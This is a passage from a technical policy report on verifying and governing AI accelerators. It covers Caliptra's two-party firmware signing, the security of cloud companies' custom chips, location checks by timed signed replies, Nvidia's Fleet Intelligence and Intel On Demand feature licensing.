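The vendor sets its key hash at the factory, and the owner can set its own after delivery. Once the owner does, neither can load new firmware without the other's signature. The owner can refuse an update by withholding its signature, but it cannot replace the vendor's firmware with its own.

If the owner never sets a hash, the image still needs an owner signature, but the boot ROM accepts whatever owner key comes with the image. The vendor could then create a new key and sign as the owner. Caliptra would start the firmware, but its attestation certificate would show the unfamiliar key's hash and that the fuses contained no owner hash.

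Suppose a cloud company buys accelerators that use Caliptra in subsystem mode and sets its own key hash in each one. The vendor later prepares an update without asking the cloud company. It signs the update and includes the cloud company's public key, which is no secret, but it has to leave the owner's signature blank. When the chip powers on:

1. The vendor's key list matches the fuses, and the vendor has not revoked the key.
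2. The cloud company's public key matches the owner's hash.
3. The vendor's signatures are valid.
4. The owner's signature is missing, so the check fails.

The boot ROM reports a fatal error and doesn't start the firmware. Caliptra therefore never approves the accelerator's other firmware, and the accelerator cannot start normally until someone supplies an image with both signatures. If the vendor tries the same update on a running chip, Caliptra rejects the new firmware and keeps running the old version, according to the boot ROM specification in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*.

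The table shows the outcome at power-on for other combinations, assuming the vendor's signatures are valid.

| Owner's part of the image | Owner's hash set | Owner's hash not set |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's key, no signature | Rejected | Rejected |
| Vendor's substitute key and matching signature | Rejected | Starts, but attestation shows the substitute key |
| Cloud company's key and signature | Starts | Starts |

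An owner who sells a chip needs a way to hand over this power. The Open Compute Project has a standard for transferring ownership, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* explains how version 2 applies it. The chip can keep the current owner's key hash in a separate record, protected by a secret key of its own. When this record is "locked", its hash overrides the one in the fuses. If someone damages a locked record and recovery fails, the chip does not start. An owner who relies on the fuses alone has no standard way to replace the key and depends on whatever method the vendor provides.

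### Could keyholders use the owner's signature?

Caliptra's two-party check is useful for multi-party control because it stops the vendor from changing the rules by itself. In subsystem mode, the party with the owner's key could refuse to sign firmware that removed a license check.

That party must not be the company that the license is supposed to restrain, because that company would approve the change. Both signatures could also come from one organization if the vendor and the owner are the same company, as when a cloud company designs accelerators for its own data centers.

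Outside keyholders could take the owner's role instead. IBM's *Ownership and control of firmware in Open Compute Project devices* (2018) pointed out that a device's firmware owner need not have bought the device or even possess it. A regulator, an auditor and an international agency could share the owner's private keys and use threshold signatures so that any two of them could approve firmware, though the chip could not detect how many had agreed.

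Alternatively, the regulator could hold the owner's elliptic-curve key and the auditor the owner's post-quantum key. The chip itself would then require approval from both, as well as from the vendor. CHIPS Alliance did not design the double signatures for this purpose, and splitting the keys this way would weaken their protection against quantum computers. Everyone would also have to agree, so one lost key could block all future updates.

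Either arrangement would leave several loopholes for a hostile buyer or vendor:

- The ownership record can override the fuses. Keyholders who had set only the fuses might find that the buyer had locked a record with its own key. They would need to lock the record to their own key first, or disable the transfer feature.
- The vendor's start-up code tells Caliptra which owner's hash to use. This code is in the vendor's own boot ROM, so keyholders would have to inspect it before manufacture.
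- Someone can switch off rollback protection after delivery by setting a fuse. Caliptra reports this in its attestation, but the vendor decides who has permission to set such fuses.
- In passive mode, the boot ROM checks the two signatures only on Caliptra's own firmware. The vendor could still change a license check elsewhere in the chip.

Even without these loopholes, the signatures control which firmware starts, not how much work the chip does. Keyholders who had approved a version could not withdraw their approval from a chip already running it. The signed header contains an expiry date, but it applies to the certificates that Caliptra issues. After that date, a remote verifier could reject the chip's reports, but the chip would keep working.

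To limit the work, someone would have to add an operating license and a counter. In subsystem mode, Caliptra already controls a wire that signals when another processor on the chip may run its firmware, and vendors can build circuits that block the processor until the signal arrives. A future design could presumably make this signal depend on a valid license as well. Current versions use the signal for firmware approval and withdraw it only to install updates.

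### Products with Caliptra

Public evidence of finished products lags behind the specification. The table separates products from plans and includes OpenTitan, another open root of trust, for comparison.

| Product or plan | Connection to Caliptra | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Axiado's TCU, a security chip for servers | Caliptra 1.0 is an option | Announced; shipments with the option unconfirmed |
| Chips for Microsoft's and Google's data centers | The companies were expected to require Caliptra | Reported plan |
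| OpenTitan chip in Chromebooks | A separate design that shares some components | Shipping |

The first entry comes from Axiado. SemiAnalysis spoke to engineers around the project's launch in 2022 and reported the expected requirement in *Caliptra*. Nvidia and AMD help develop Caliptra, but that doesn't mean that any particular GPU contains it, or that the GPU's owner can use the second signature.

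OpenTitan shows that an open root of trust can reach mass production. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that the chip was in commercially available Chromebooks after seven years of work. Google also expected to deploy it in its data centers later that year, according to lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks first production deployment*.

### Open code and finished chips

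Open code is especially valuable to keyholders who don't trust each other, because each can hire its own experts to look for flaws or hidden functions without the vendor's permission. In an outside review, NCC Group (2023) set out to check, among other things, whether Caliptra clears secrets from memory after use and whether its defenses against fault injection are sound.

For firmware, keyholders can also confirm that a chip runs the code they reviewed. If the build process is repeatable, anyone who compiles the same code gets an identical file. Each keyholder can then compile the code, hash the resulting file and compare that hash with the one in the chip's attestation report. Keyholders cannot do this with Nvidia's firmware, which is closed. However, vendors can add their own firmware to Caliptra's subsystem and do not have to publish it.

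The circuits are much harder to check. A chip with secretly altered circuits could run different firmware and still report the approved hash. CHIPS Alliance requires vendors to use the subsystem's main components unchanged if they want to use the Caliptra trademark. This gives vendors a commercial reason to comply, but it doesn't show whether a particular chip does. The Caliptra specification doesn't cover how a factory turns the design into silicon, and it excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package.

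Inspectors could buy chips at random, remove their layers one by one and compare microscope images with the published design. Caliptra's small size would help, because it should occupy less than one square millimeter of a large chip. A backdoor in the factory's master design would appear in every copy, so a few samples might be enough. But the inspectors would have to recognize a very small change, and because the examination destroys the chip, they could not directly check the chips that went into use.

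They would also have to examine circuits outside Caliptra. The vendor's circuits supply Caliptra's fuse values and many of its measurements. CHIPS Alliance's threat model lists false measurements from the rest of the chip as an attack but gives no countermeasure. The wire meant to stop unapproved firmware from running also ends in the vendor's part of the chip. If the vendor left it disconnected, the accelerator would run firmware even if Caliptra had rejected it.

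## Security in the cloud companies' own AI chips

Caliptra's two firmware signatures, the vendor's and the owner's, limit a chip's vendor only if someone else holds the owner's key. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators for their own data centers, so one company can be the vendor, the owner and the operator. That company then signs the firmware, employs the technicians and decides what outsiders may inspect.

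| Accelerator | Who designs it | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | Google, and recently some customers |
| Trainium | Amazon | Amazon |
| Maia | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| MTIA | Meta | Meta |
| Instinct | AMD | The companies that buy it |

Some of the most advanced AI models depend on these chips, so keyholders who could check only Nvidia GPUs would miss a large amount of computing. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs, according to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). The AI company Anthropic is also a large customer. Its TPU deal is expanding to 3.5 gigawatts of computing in 2027, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, and TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* reported a 5-gigawatt deal for Amazon's Trainium. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear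 reactor.

### Google's Titan chip

Titan is a small security chip that Google puts in its servers and other data-center equipment. It sits between a processor and the flash memory that holds the processor's start-up firmware. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* describes what happens when a machine powers on:

1. Titan keeps the processor switched off while Titan's own boot ROM runs and tests Titan's memory.
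2. The boot ROM checks the signature on Titan's firmware and starts it.
3. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the processor's firmware. The processor cannot read that firmware until the check succeeds.
4. Titan lets the processor start. The processor can then send Titan hashes of the software it loads next.

Google signs both sets of firmware and can pair Titan with a CPU or an AI accelerator. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* also lists Caliptra as a root of trust for CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, but this does not establish that any particular TPU generation contains it.

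Each Titan chip creates its own secret during manufacturing, in an automated room with no people. It burns the secret into its fuses and gives the factory equipment only the matching public key, which Google stores in a database. Unlike the H100's fused key, this secret never exists outside the chip. But an outsider would need access to Google's database to tell a genuine Titan chip from an imitation.

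### Machines that need permission to join

Google also uses Titan to control which machines may work together. A machine can exchange traffic with others only if it has a credential, which consists of a private key and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Google Cloud says it encrypts each credential so that Titan will unlock it only if the machine has started the intended software.

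Suppose researchers find a flaw in version A of the operating system's core, and Google releases version B. Google issues new credentials that work only with version B and revokes the old ones. A machine still running version A cannot unlock its new credential, so it receives no jobs or user data until it is repaired.

This is close to an operating license, since a machine that loses its approval is removed from the fleet. If a regulator and an auditor had to co-sign every credential, Google could not add a machine to a training cluster without them. Large training runs need many machines that communicate with each other, so this could be a powerful restriction.

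It would still have serious weaknesses against Google itself. The other machines enforce the rule by refusing to communicate, but the accelerator itself keeps working. Google also installs the certificate authority's public keys on its machines, so it could install different keys and issue credentials without the outsiders. A technician might also be able to steal an unlocked credential by tapping the wiring between the CPU and a separate Titan chip. Google includes this attack in its threat model and is working on a defense that uses Caliptra.

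### Private AI Compute

Google has built its most detailed protections for TPUs into Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on private data from people's phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that nobody but the user, not even Google, can access the data.

The service runs its CPU programs in virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The models run on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform, which it introduced with Trillium, the sixth TPU generation. Administrators cannot open a command line on these machines, and only attested programs can run on them. Google described the result as comparable to a typical TEE.

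The security company NCC Group reviewed the service for Google. The account by its consultants Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, shows how a request reaches a TPU:

1. The phone encrypts the request for a public key that is built into its software. It sends the request through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Google.
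2. The first Google server to handle the request must show that it runs approved software. It sends an attestation report to Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network.
3. If the report is acceptable, Borg Prime gives the server a signed token that expires after a limited time.
4. The server shows the token to Keystore, a Google service that holds the private key. Keystore then uses the key on the server's behalf.
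5. The server passes the request through other approved servers to a TPU. The servers authenticate each other before they exchange data.
6. The TPU runs the model, and the answer goes through a safety filter on its way back to the phone.

The phone relies on a key, and Google's own systems control which servers may use it. The phone never checks a report from the TPU, so Google called this attestation "internal-facing."

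Google also publishes a hash of each server program before the program handles any requests, which creates a public record that Google cannot easily deny later. But outsiders cannot confirm from this record that a given TPU is running a particular program. Google said in 2025 that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in future releases, which would help them check this.

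### What the auditors could check

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the review. They spent 21 of those on the overall architecture, including the TPU platform, and 64 on a closer look at selected software, such as the encryption between servers. The review did not cover AMD's technology for protecting the CPUs.

Even invited auditors had to take some of Google's claims on trust. They wanted to know whether a crashing program would leave a copy of its memory, which could contain private data. They lacked permission to check, so Google's staff shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no copy appeared. Google said that only these three programs handled unprocessed user data, but the auditors had no feasible way to confirm it.

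Anderson and colleagues concluded that the service protects users well against a dishonest employee, even one with high-level access to many servers. It does not protect them against Google as an organization. Google could, for example, have Borg Prime issue a false token to a modified server that sent copies of the data elsewhere.

The auditors considered this unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware can always add a hidden way to get data out. In theory, several independent companies could split each computation so that none of them saw the data. But running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks such methods can handle today.

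Keyholders would face the same problem with a report on what a TPU is doing. Google makes the chip, runs the service that checks the report, and holds the keys that make the result believable. With Nvidia GPUs in a Google data center, at least two companies would have to cooperate to deceive an inspector who checked the GPU's report directly, unless someone broke the hardware's security.

### TPUs outside Google's control

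In November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx, a system that combines its accelerators with AMD's EPYC CPUs. Gibson (2026) reported in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* that both companies called it the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. Until then, customers could not attach TPUs to Google's protected virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*.

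According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the protected area extends from the CPU to the TPUs. The system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory. AMD says data stays encrypted in the host's memory and on its way to the TPU, and that the hardware isolates it while the TPU works.

| Question | Private AI Compute | TPU 8tx |
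|---|---|---|
| What are the checks based on? | Google's Titan chip and AMD's CPUs | AMD's CPUs, with other details unpublished |
| Does it protect data on the TPU from administrators? | Yes | Yes, according to Google and AMD |
| Can an outsider check a report from the TPU itself? | Not in the first release | Unpublished |
| Who has reviewed it? | NCC Group, in part | Google reviewed AMD's security firmware |
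| Can customers rent it? | No, it serves Google's own products | Announced as "coming soon" |

The TPU 8tx depends on its host in much the same way as Nvidia's GPUs do. Its hosts use AMD's Zen 5 design, so attacks on AMD's processors matter here too. StackWarp affected Zen 5 before AMD released updates.

The new system matters more now that TPUs are being installed outside Google's own data centers. Google has nearly 100 TPU customers, and some can install the chips in their own data centers. TechRadar reported that selected customers will be able to do this with the TPU 8tx, and that Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud. In these cases, Google supplies the chips but doesn't operate them. This gives Google a commercial reason to build attestation that works at sites it doesn't control, because developers will want proof before sending model weights there. Outside keyholders could use the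 same attestation reports.

### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and AMD

Amazon runs its Trainium chips in servers built on a system called Nitro. Nitro moves networking, storage and management from the main processor to separate cards that Amazon designs, and a security chip protects the motherboard's firmware. Amazon says its employees cannot log in to these servers or read customers' data in memory. NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine this claim.

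Nitro protects customers from Amazon's staff, but it does not limit Amazon as a company, which supplies Nitro's firmware and could presumably change it. Keyholders would also need a signed report from the Trainium chip about its own firmware to verify the accelerator directly, and Nitro's checks on the server are not such a report.

Microsoft announced a security chip called Cerberus in 2017 and shared the design through the Open Compute Project. Like Titan, it checks firmware in flash memory before a processor can use it, and the design also covers add-on components. In 2024 Microsoft announced that all its new servers would include an integrated security module, a chip that keeps encryption keys in dedicated hardware. This makes keys harder to steal, but a regulator could not use it to see what a Maia accelerator was computing.

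Meta uses its MTIA chips in its own data centers, so it has the same combination of roles as Google. AMD sells its Instinct GPUs to other companies, as Nvidia does. An Instinct buyer therefore has a separate manufacturer that could vouch for the chip, and keyholders could compare the owner's claims with the manufacturer's.

### Approval by several employees

Google already uses a form of multi-party authorization internally to stop one dishonest employee, or a hacker with one stolen account, from doing serious damage.

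| Action | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| Changing the source code of important software | A second person, who reviews the change |
| Running software in Google's data centers | Reviewers, with an automatic check before it runs |
| Signing Titan's firmware | A quorum, using a key stored offline |
| Registering the factory device that vouches for new Titan chips | A set number of people from a larger group (k of n) |
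| Sensitive administrative actions | More than one person |

Google described code review as multi-party authorization in a book on secure systems. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains an automatic check that applies to all services on Borg, Google's system for running software across its data centers.

These controls show that a large company can require several approvals without halting its work. The quorum for Titan's firmware is especially relevant because whoever controls that firmware controls what Titan will accept.

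But employees of one company are not independent keyholders. They have the same managers, and the company can replace any of them who refuses. A court or government can also order the company to act, and then all of them may have to comply.

As a rough illustration, if any two of three employees can approve firmware and each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the risk of a harmful approval is about 0.7%, as in the earlier example of stolen keys. Adding a 5% chance that the company's leaders order a harmful approval and everyone obeys raises the total risk to about 5.7%. Requiring approval from ten employees instead of two would remove most of the original 0.7% but would not reduce the risk from the leaders.

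### How outsiders could take part

An outside body could join some of Google's existing controls if Google agreed. The table shows three possibilities and an obvious way around each.

| Existing control | Possible role for an outside keyholder | What Google could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum for Titan's firmware | Hold a share of the key that every signature needs | Keep using firmware that already has a signature |
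| Credentials for machines | Co-sign each credential | Make its machines trust a different certificate authority |
| Public record of software hashes | Review the code behind each hash | Run other software on machines outside the service |

The first option would probably need few changes to the hardware, since Google already requires a quorum. The outside keyholder would also need to see the firmware's source code.

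Google has opened its systems to outsiders when it had a reason to. For some tests of its Gemini models, Google DeepMind (2026) used confidential computing to hide the evaluators' questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. Google also worked with Apple to run part of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for private AI requests, in Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that outside security researchers can verify the service's privacy commitments. This deployment uses Nvidia's confidential computing instead of TPUs, and Apple had the bargaining power of a very large customer.

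A regulator without such cooperation would need a component the company did not make or control. This could be a second root of trust on the accelerator, whose keys the regulator had registered itself, or a separate device that monitored the connections between servers. The company would still have to let someone install it, and inspectors would have to make sure nobody moved the work to machines without one.

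## Checking where a chip is

Keyholders can register a chip's public key and check its firmware remotely, but neither step shows which country the chip is in. This matters because inspectors who can visit a data center in Singapore may have no access to its chips after someone smuggles them abroad. Location verification is any method of checking where a chip is. Interest in it comes mainly from US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced accelerators to China.

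### Timing a signed reply

The most discussed method measures how quickly a chip answers a message over the internet. O'Gara and colleagues described the exchange between a chip and a landmark server, a trusted computer in a known place:

1. The server sends the chip a random nonce and records the time.
2. The operator's network and host computer pass the nonce to the chip, which signs it with its secret device key.
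3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's registered public key.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a distance.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the round-trip time sets a maximum distance:

d = c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the message travels both ways.

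Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds (ms). Light could travel 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Light is about a third slower in optical fiber, so the limit is about 1,000 km if the message went by fiber. Either way, the chip cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, or even on Hainan, an island in the far south of China about 2,000 km away.

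| Round-trip time | Maximum distance in a vacuum | Maximum distance in fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km |
| 45 ms | 6,750 km | 4,500 km |

A dishonest operator can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. If a chip in Singapore waits 35 ms before answering, the server can no longer rule out Beijing. A chip in Beijing cannot seem close to Singapore, because it cannot sign the nonce before receiving it and the round trip takes at least 30 ms. A relay computer near the server would not help, because it lacks the key and would have to forward the nonce to Beijing.

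O'Gara and colleagues suggested that regulators could treat a slow reply as a failed check. If the measurements cannot rule out a forbidden country, regulators would assume the chip may be there.

### Estimates that an operator can beat

The guarantee holds only if the server uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Radio and laser links between satellites reach that speed, so using the slower speed of light in fiber assumes that the message traveled through fiber.

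Real internet traffic is slower still, because cables take detours and routers add delay. Many location methods therefore estimate distance from typical traffic speeds, which gives a more precise answer but lets an operator cheat. Suppose a regulator finds that ordinary traffic in Southeast Asia covers about 60 km for each millisecond of round-trip time. If a chip replied to a server in Singapore in 25 ms, the regulator would estimate that it was 1,500 km away. But an operator who rented a nearly straight private fiber line could get a reply in the same time from a chip in Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore.

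O'Gara and colleagues wrote that satellite connections and private fiber could produce unexpectedly fast replies. They proposed using many servers and measurements to make a false location harder to maintain. Under the strict limit, a fast private line does not help the operator cheat, because the regulator has already assumed the fastest possible route. However, the strict limit also causes more chips that are where their operators say they are to fail the check.

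### Where to put the servers

A chip's reply to one server places the chip somewhere inside a circle around that server. With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. If the circles use the strict limit, an operator who delays some replies only makes those circles larger, so the overlap still contains the chip.

The servers have to be much closer to chips that are near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city in less than a millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border. No connection to a server in Singapore could be fast enough to show this.

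Keyholders could put a server inside the data center, where network delay is smallest. But the owner could move the server and the chips to another country together. Someone the keyholders trust would have to guard the server, or other servers would have to check its location.

O'Gara and colleagues warned that attackers could also flood a server with traffic or tamper with its clock. They cited a method that still works if an attacker controls some of the servers. Keyholders who distrust each other could also run their own servers. A regulator whose own server receives a valid reply in 10 ms doesn't have to rely on anyone else's measurement, though it still has to trust the chip's key.

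### Precision and false alarms

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Beijing, but not a data center in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

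Twenty miles corresponds to a round trip of only about a third of a millisecond in fiber, so small delays matter, including the time the chip takes to sign. If a chip takes 5 ms to sign, the server has to either add 750 km to the maximum distance or subtract the signing time, which is reliable only if no chip can sign faster. Current Nvidia GPUs also receive signing requests through the driver on the host, which adds delay. Nvidia designed this path for attestation, where a few extra milliseconds are harmless.

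Congestion can only lengthen a round trip, so a server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. Repetition also reduces false alarms. If a regulator checked 100,000 GPUs every day and one correctly located chip in 1,000 failed by chance, it would have about 100 false alarms a day. Three attempts at different hours would remove most of these. Repeating the test would not help if a damaged undersea cable forced all of a site's traffic onto a longer route for a week, because every chip there would keep failing.

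False alarms would be a nuisance if failing a location check led to a phone call from the regulator, but if it disabled the chip, a broken cable could shut down a lawful data center.

### What a fast reply leaves open

A chip in an approved data center can pass every timing test while a customer in a forbidden country uses it over the internet, because the server measures only its distance to the chip. The tests also don't show what the chip is computing, so they wouldn't detect an executive secretly training a dangerous model in the registered building.

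The method also cannot locate a chip that has stopped responding. If 200 of a company's 20,000 GPUs stop responding, they may be broken, switched off, sold, or running in another country without a connection to the server. The keyholders know only when each chip last responded and how far from the server it could have been then, so they have to send someone to find out what happened to it.

A copied device key defeats the check. A cheap computer in Singapore could use the copy to sign each nonce quickly and correctly while the GPU ran in another country.

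### Inspections, inventories and satellites

Other methods can fill some of these gaps, each with weaknesses of its own.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | A chip's key is within some distance of a server | Limited precision; fails if someone copies the key |
| Inspection | Which chips are in a building on one day | Cost; the chips can move afterward |
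| Inventory | Which chips the owner says it has | The owner can lie |
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | Where an antenna is | False signals; the antenna may be far from the chip |
| Internet records | The likely route and region of a chip's traffic | The operator can send traffic through another country |

Inspections work well with inventories. Suppose a company lists 20,000 GPUs at one site but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If an inspector picks 100 serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 100 are there is about 0.6%. To expose counterfeits, the inspector could also have each chip sign a nonce on the spot, with the building's outside connection unplugged so that no distant chip could respond instead.

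GPS can't reliably show where a chip is, because anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate its signals. Accelerators also sit indoors in metal racks, so the owner would need to install an antenna outside and run a cable to the machines. O'Gara and colleagues noted that some newer services, such as an authenticated signal from Europe's Galileo satellites, are harder to fake. But an owner might still record genuine signals in one place and replay them in another. A secure clock near the chip could show that the replayed signals were late.

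Satellites could instead carry the timed messages between chip and server. This would avoid the indirect routes that internet traffic takes and could locate chips more precisely near borders, but somebody would have to pay for the antennas and the satellite service.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia runs the largest known program for reporting where AI chips are, a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Its original purpose was to help data centers find faults and idle machines. The operator installs software called the agent on each server, and the agent sends data to Nvidia's cloud service.

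The agent records the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory and workload level, according to Nvidia (2026). It also records the state of the host's processor, disks, network and drivers. The agent cannot change any settings on the machine. Nvidia has published its source code, so operators can see what it collects.

The GPU signs only a small part of this. According to Nvidia's launch post, the agent collects firmware measurements signed by the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service daily or on request. The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, though it can also monitor Hopper GPUs.

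| Information | Source | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware measurements | GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Power, temperature and workload level | GPU, through the driver | No |
| State of the host computer | Operating system | No |
| Compute zone (a group of machines at one location) | Label supplied by the operator | No |

The unsigned data passes through software the operator controls. Nvidia's *Architecture* shows the path from the GPU through the driver and two other programs to the agent. An operator who wanted to hide a training run could alter any of these programs to report idle GPUs, and the signed firmware measurements would still be correct.

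Nvidia's method for establishing location is less clear. Nvidia's *Inventory* states that the service displays compute zones as the agent reports them, and the operator types in that label when enrolling the machine. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the system also uses communication delays. However, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 mention a location field but no timing test.

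If Nvidia relies on labels and internet addresses to check location, an operator could move the GPUs, keep the old label and send the reports through a computer in the approved country. A timing test would make this much harder. Nvidia could probably add one to the existing service, since each enrolled agent already has an address for obtaining nonces.

Operators can also ask for an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, a feature added in version 1.5. The signature would stop an operator from editing the report before giving it to an auditor, but the information the operator entered could still be false.

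### From option to requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, describing it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said that its GPUs contained no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026.

Pressure over smuggling then led Nvidia to require some cloud companies to register with Fleet Intelligence. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia extended the requirement to all non-US neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, will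 use the records in audits. At the time of the announcement, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would legally require location verification.

In addition to using the software, Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

More than 100,000 data-center GPUs already use the service. That is a substantial trial of the technology but a small part of the world's AI computing, since one leading developer may use that many chips to train a single model. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia did not say when the new requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that refuses. Cloud companies in the United States are exempt, as are foreign companies that use their GPUs only for their own work.

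### A reporting channel for keyholders

Multi-party control would need a routine way to get signed reports from many GPUs at many companies, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence provides one. Keyholders who issued weekly licenses would have to contact every chip at least once a week. Fleet Intelligence already runs checks daily through the operator's own network, and operators accept the software on their machines.

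At present the reports go to Nvidia, which decides whether each GPU passes. Other keyholders could get their own reports, because the agent can export its monitoring data to other compatible servers and its open license lets anyone modify the code. A regulator and an auditor, for example, could each run a server that sends nonces, times the replies and checks the GPU's signature. They would still depend on Nvidia in the same ways as they would for any attestation of its GPUs.

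The channel cannot stop a chip. Nvidia's *Usage* lists one command that stops the agent and another that removes the machine from the service. The operator can run either at any time, and the GPU keeps working afterward. Nvidia would see that the machine had stopped reporting and could refuse to sell the operator more chips. That threat is serious for a neocloud that plans to expand, but much weaker for a company or government that already has the 20,000 GPUs it needs.

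If GPUs needed a current license to run, an operator that stopped answering location checks would lose the use of its chips. Keyholders could send a week's license only to chips that had just passed a timing test, so a chip smuggled abroad would stop within about a week unless it had a stockpile of licenses. The agent, or a program like it, could deliver the license. But the GPU's firmware would have to check the license and enforce the limit, and no current Nvidia firmware is known to do so.

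## Intel On Demand and other hardware unlocked by license

Companies have long sold other computer hardware with some functions locked until the customer buys a license. The best-documented example is Intel On Demand, first called Software Defined Silicon. Buyers of certain Xeon server processors could pay to turn on extra circuits already inside the chip, even after the server was in use. They loaded a small signed file to do this, much as the owner of an AI chip would load an operating license.

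### What Intel locked

Intel offered On Demand on some of its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors.

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| QuickAssist Technology | Encrypts and compresses data |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes queued work |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Moves and transforms data |
| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database queries |
| Software Guard Extensions (SGX), 512 GB | Enlarges the memory that SGX can protect |
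| Virtual RAID on CPU (5th generation only) | Manages groups of storage drives |

Customers could unlock up to four copies of each of the first four features, according to Lenovo Press (2023). The server maker Lenovo sold these features in bundles, such as a communications and storage suite.

None of these features is the processor's main function, and without a license its cores still run the operating system and ordinary programs. Even SGX worked without a license, though with less protected memory. The license raised the amount to 512 gigabytes. An Intel employee told a customer on the company's forum that On Demand sold upgrades, not security updates.

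### How the processor checks a license

On Demand uses five pieces of data, which Intel (2022) and the Linux kernel documentation (2022) describe.

| Item | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Processor number (PPIN) | Identifies one processor |
| Key certificate | Tells the processor whose licenses to accept |
| Activation file | Names the processor and the features to unlock |
| State certificate | Lists the processor's current licenses |
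| Meter certificate | Reports how long the customer has used each feature |

The PPIN is a 64-bit serial number that the owner can read. It doesn't have to be secret, because knowing it doesn't help anyone sign a license.

The key certificate contains a hash of a public key belonging to the OEM, the company that makes the server. The full public key comes with the activation file, and the processor presumably checks it against the stored hash, as Caliptra does with its signers' keys. The processor also authenticates the key certificate, so an owner cannot substitute their own key. Intel's documentation does not identify the key used to authenticate the certificate, but it is probably Intel's.

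An activation file has a license number, the PPIN, a code for each feature, and a type, either "one time" or "metered." The published format has no expiry date, but it reserves 28 bytes beside each feature code. The signature covers these bytes, and the processor's firmware ignores them. Intel could presumably have used them for an expiry date in a later version.

The processor stores the key certificate and the licenses in its own memory, which retains them when the power is off. This memory can be updated only a limited number of times, and the processor warns its owner after 50%, 75% and 90% of those updates. The processor also limits how many licenses the owner can install before the next power cycle (turning the server fully off and on). The counter for this has three bits, so the limit cannot exceed seven.

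Customers on the metered plan paid for use, so the processor had to record it. By default, the meter counts in seconds. The main counter runs whenever the processor has power, and another counter records the use of QuickAssist. If the main counter rises by 2,592,000 over 30 days and the QuickAssist counter rises by 648,000, the processor was on all month and the customer owes for 180 hours of QuickAssist. If the main counter rises by only half as much, either the processor was off for 15 days or the customer sent an old report.

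On processors with attestation enabled, the seller can also request signed hashes of the memory areas that hold the state and meter certificates, which would reveal any edits the customer made to the figures. Attestation reports from Nvidia's GPUs contain no comparable record of use.

### One activation from purchase to use

Suppose a company wants faster encryption on a server it bought from Lenovo a year ago. Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) sets out the steps:

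1. The company orders the upgrade and receives an authorization code by email.
2. An administrator reads the processor's PPIN through the server's management controller.
3. On Lenovo's licensing website, the administrator enters the code, the server's model and serial number, and the PPIN. The website generates an activation key, which is a file for that one processor.
4. The administrator uploads the file to the server. The processor checks it and stores the license.
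5. The administrator power cycles the server, and the new feature becomes available.
6. The company can send the processor's state report back to Lenovo, but this is optional.

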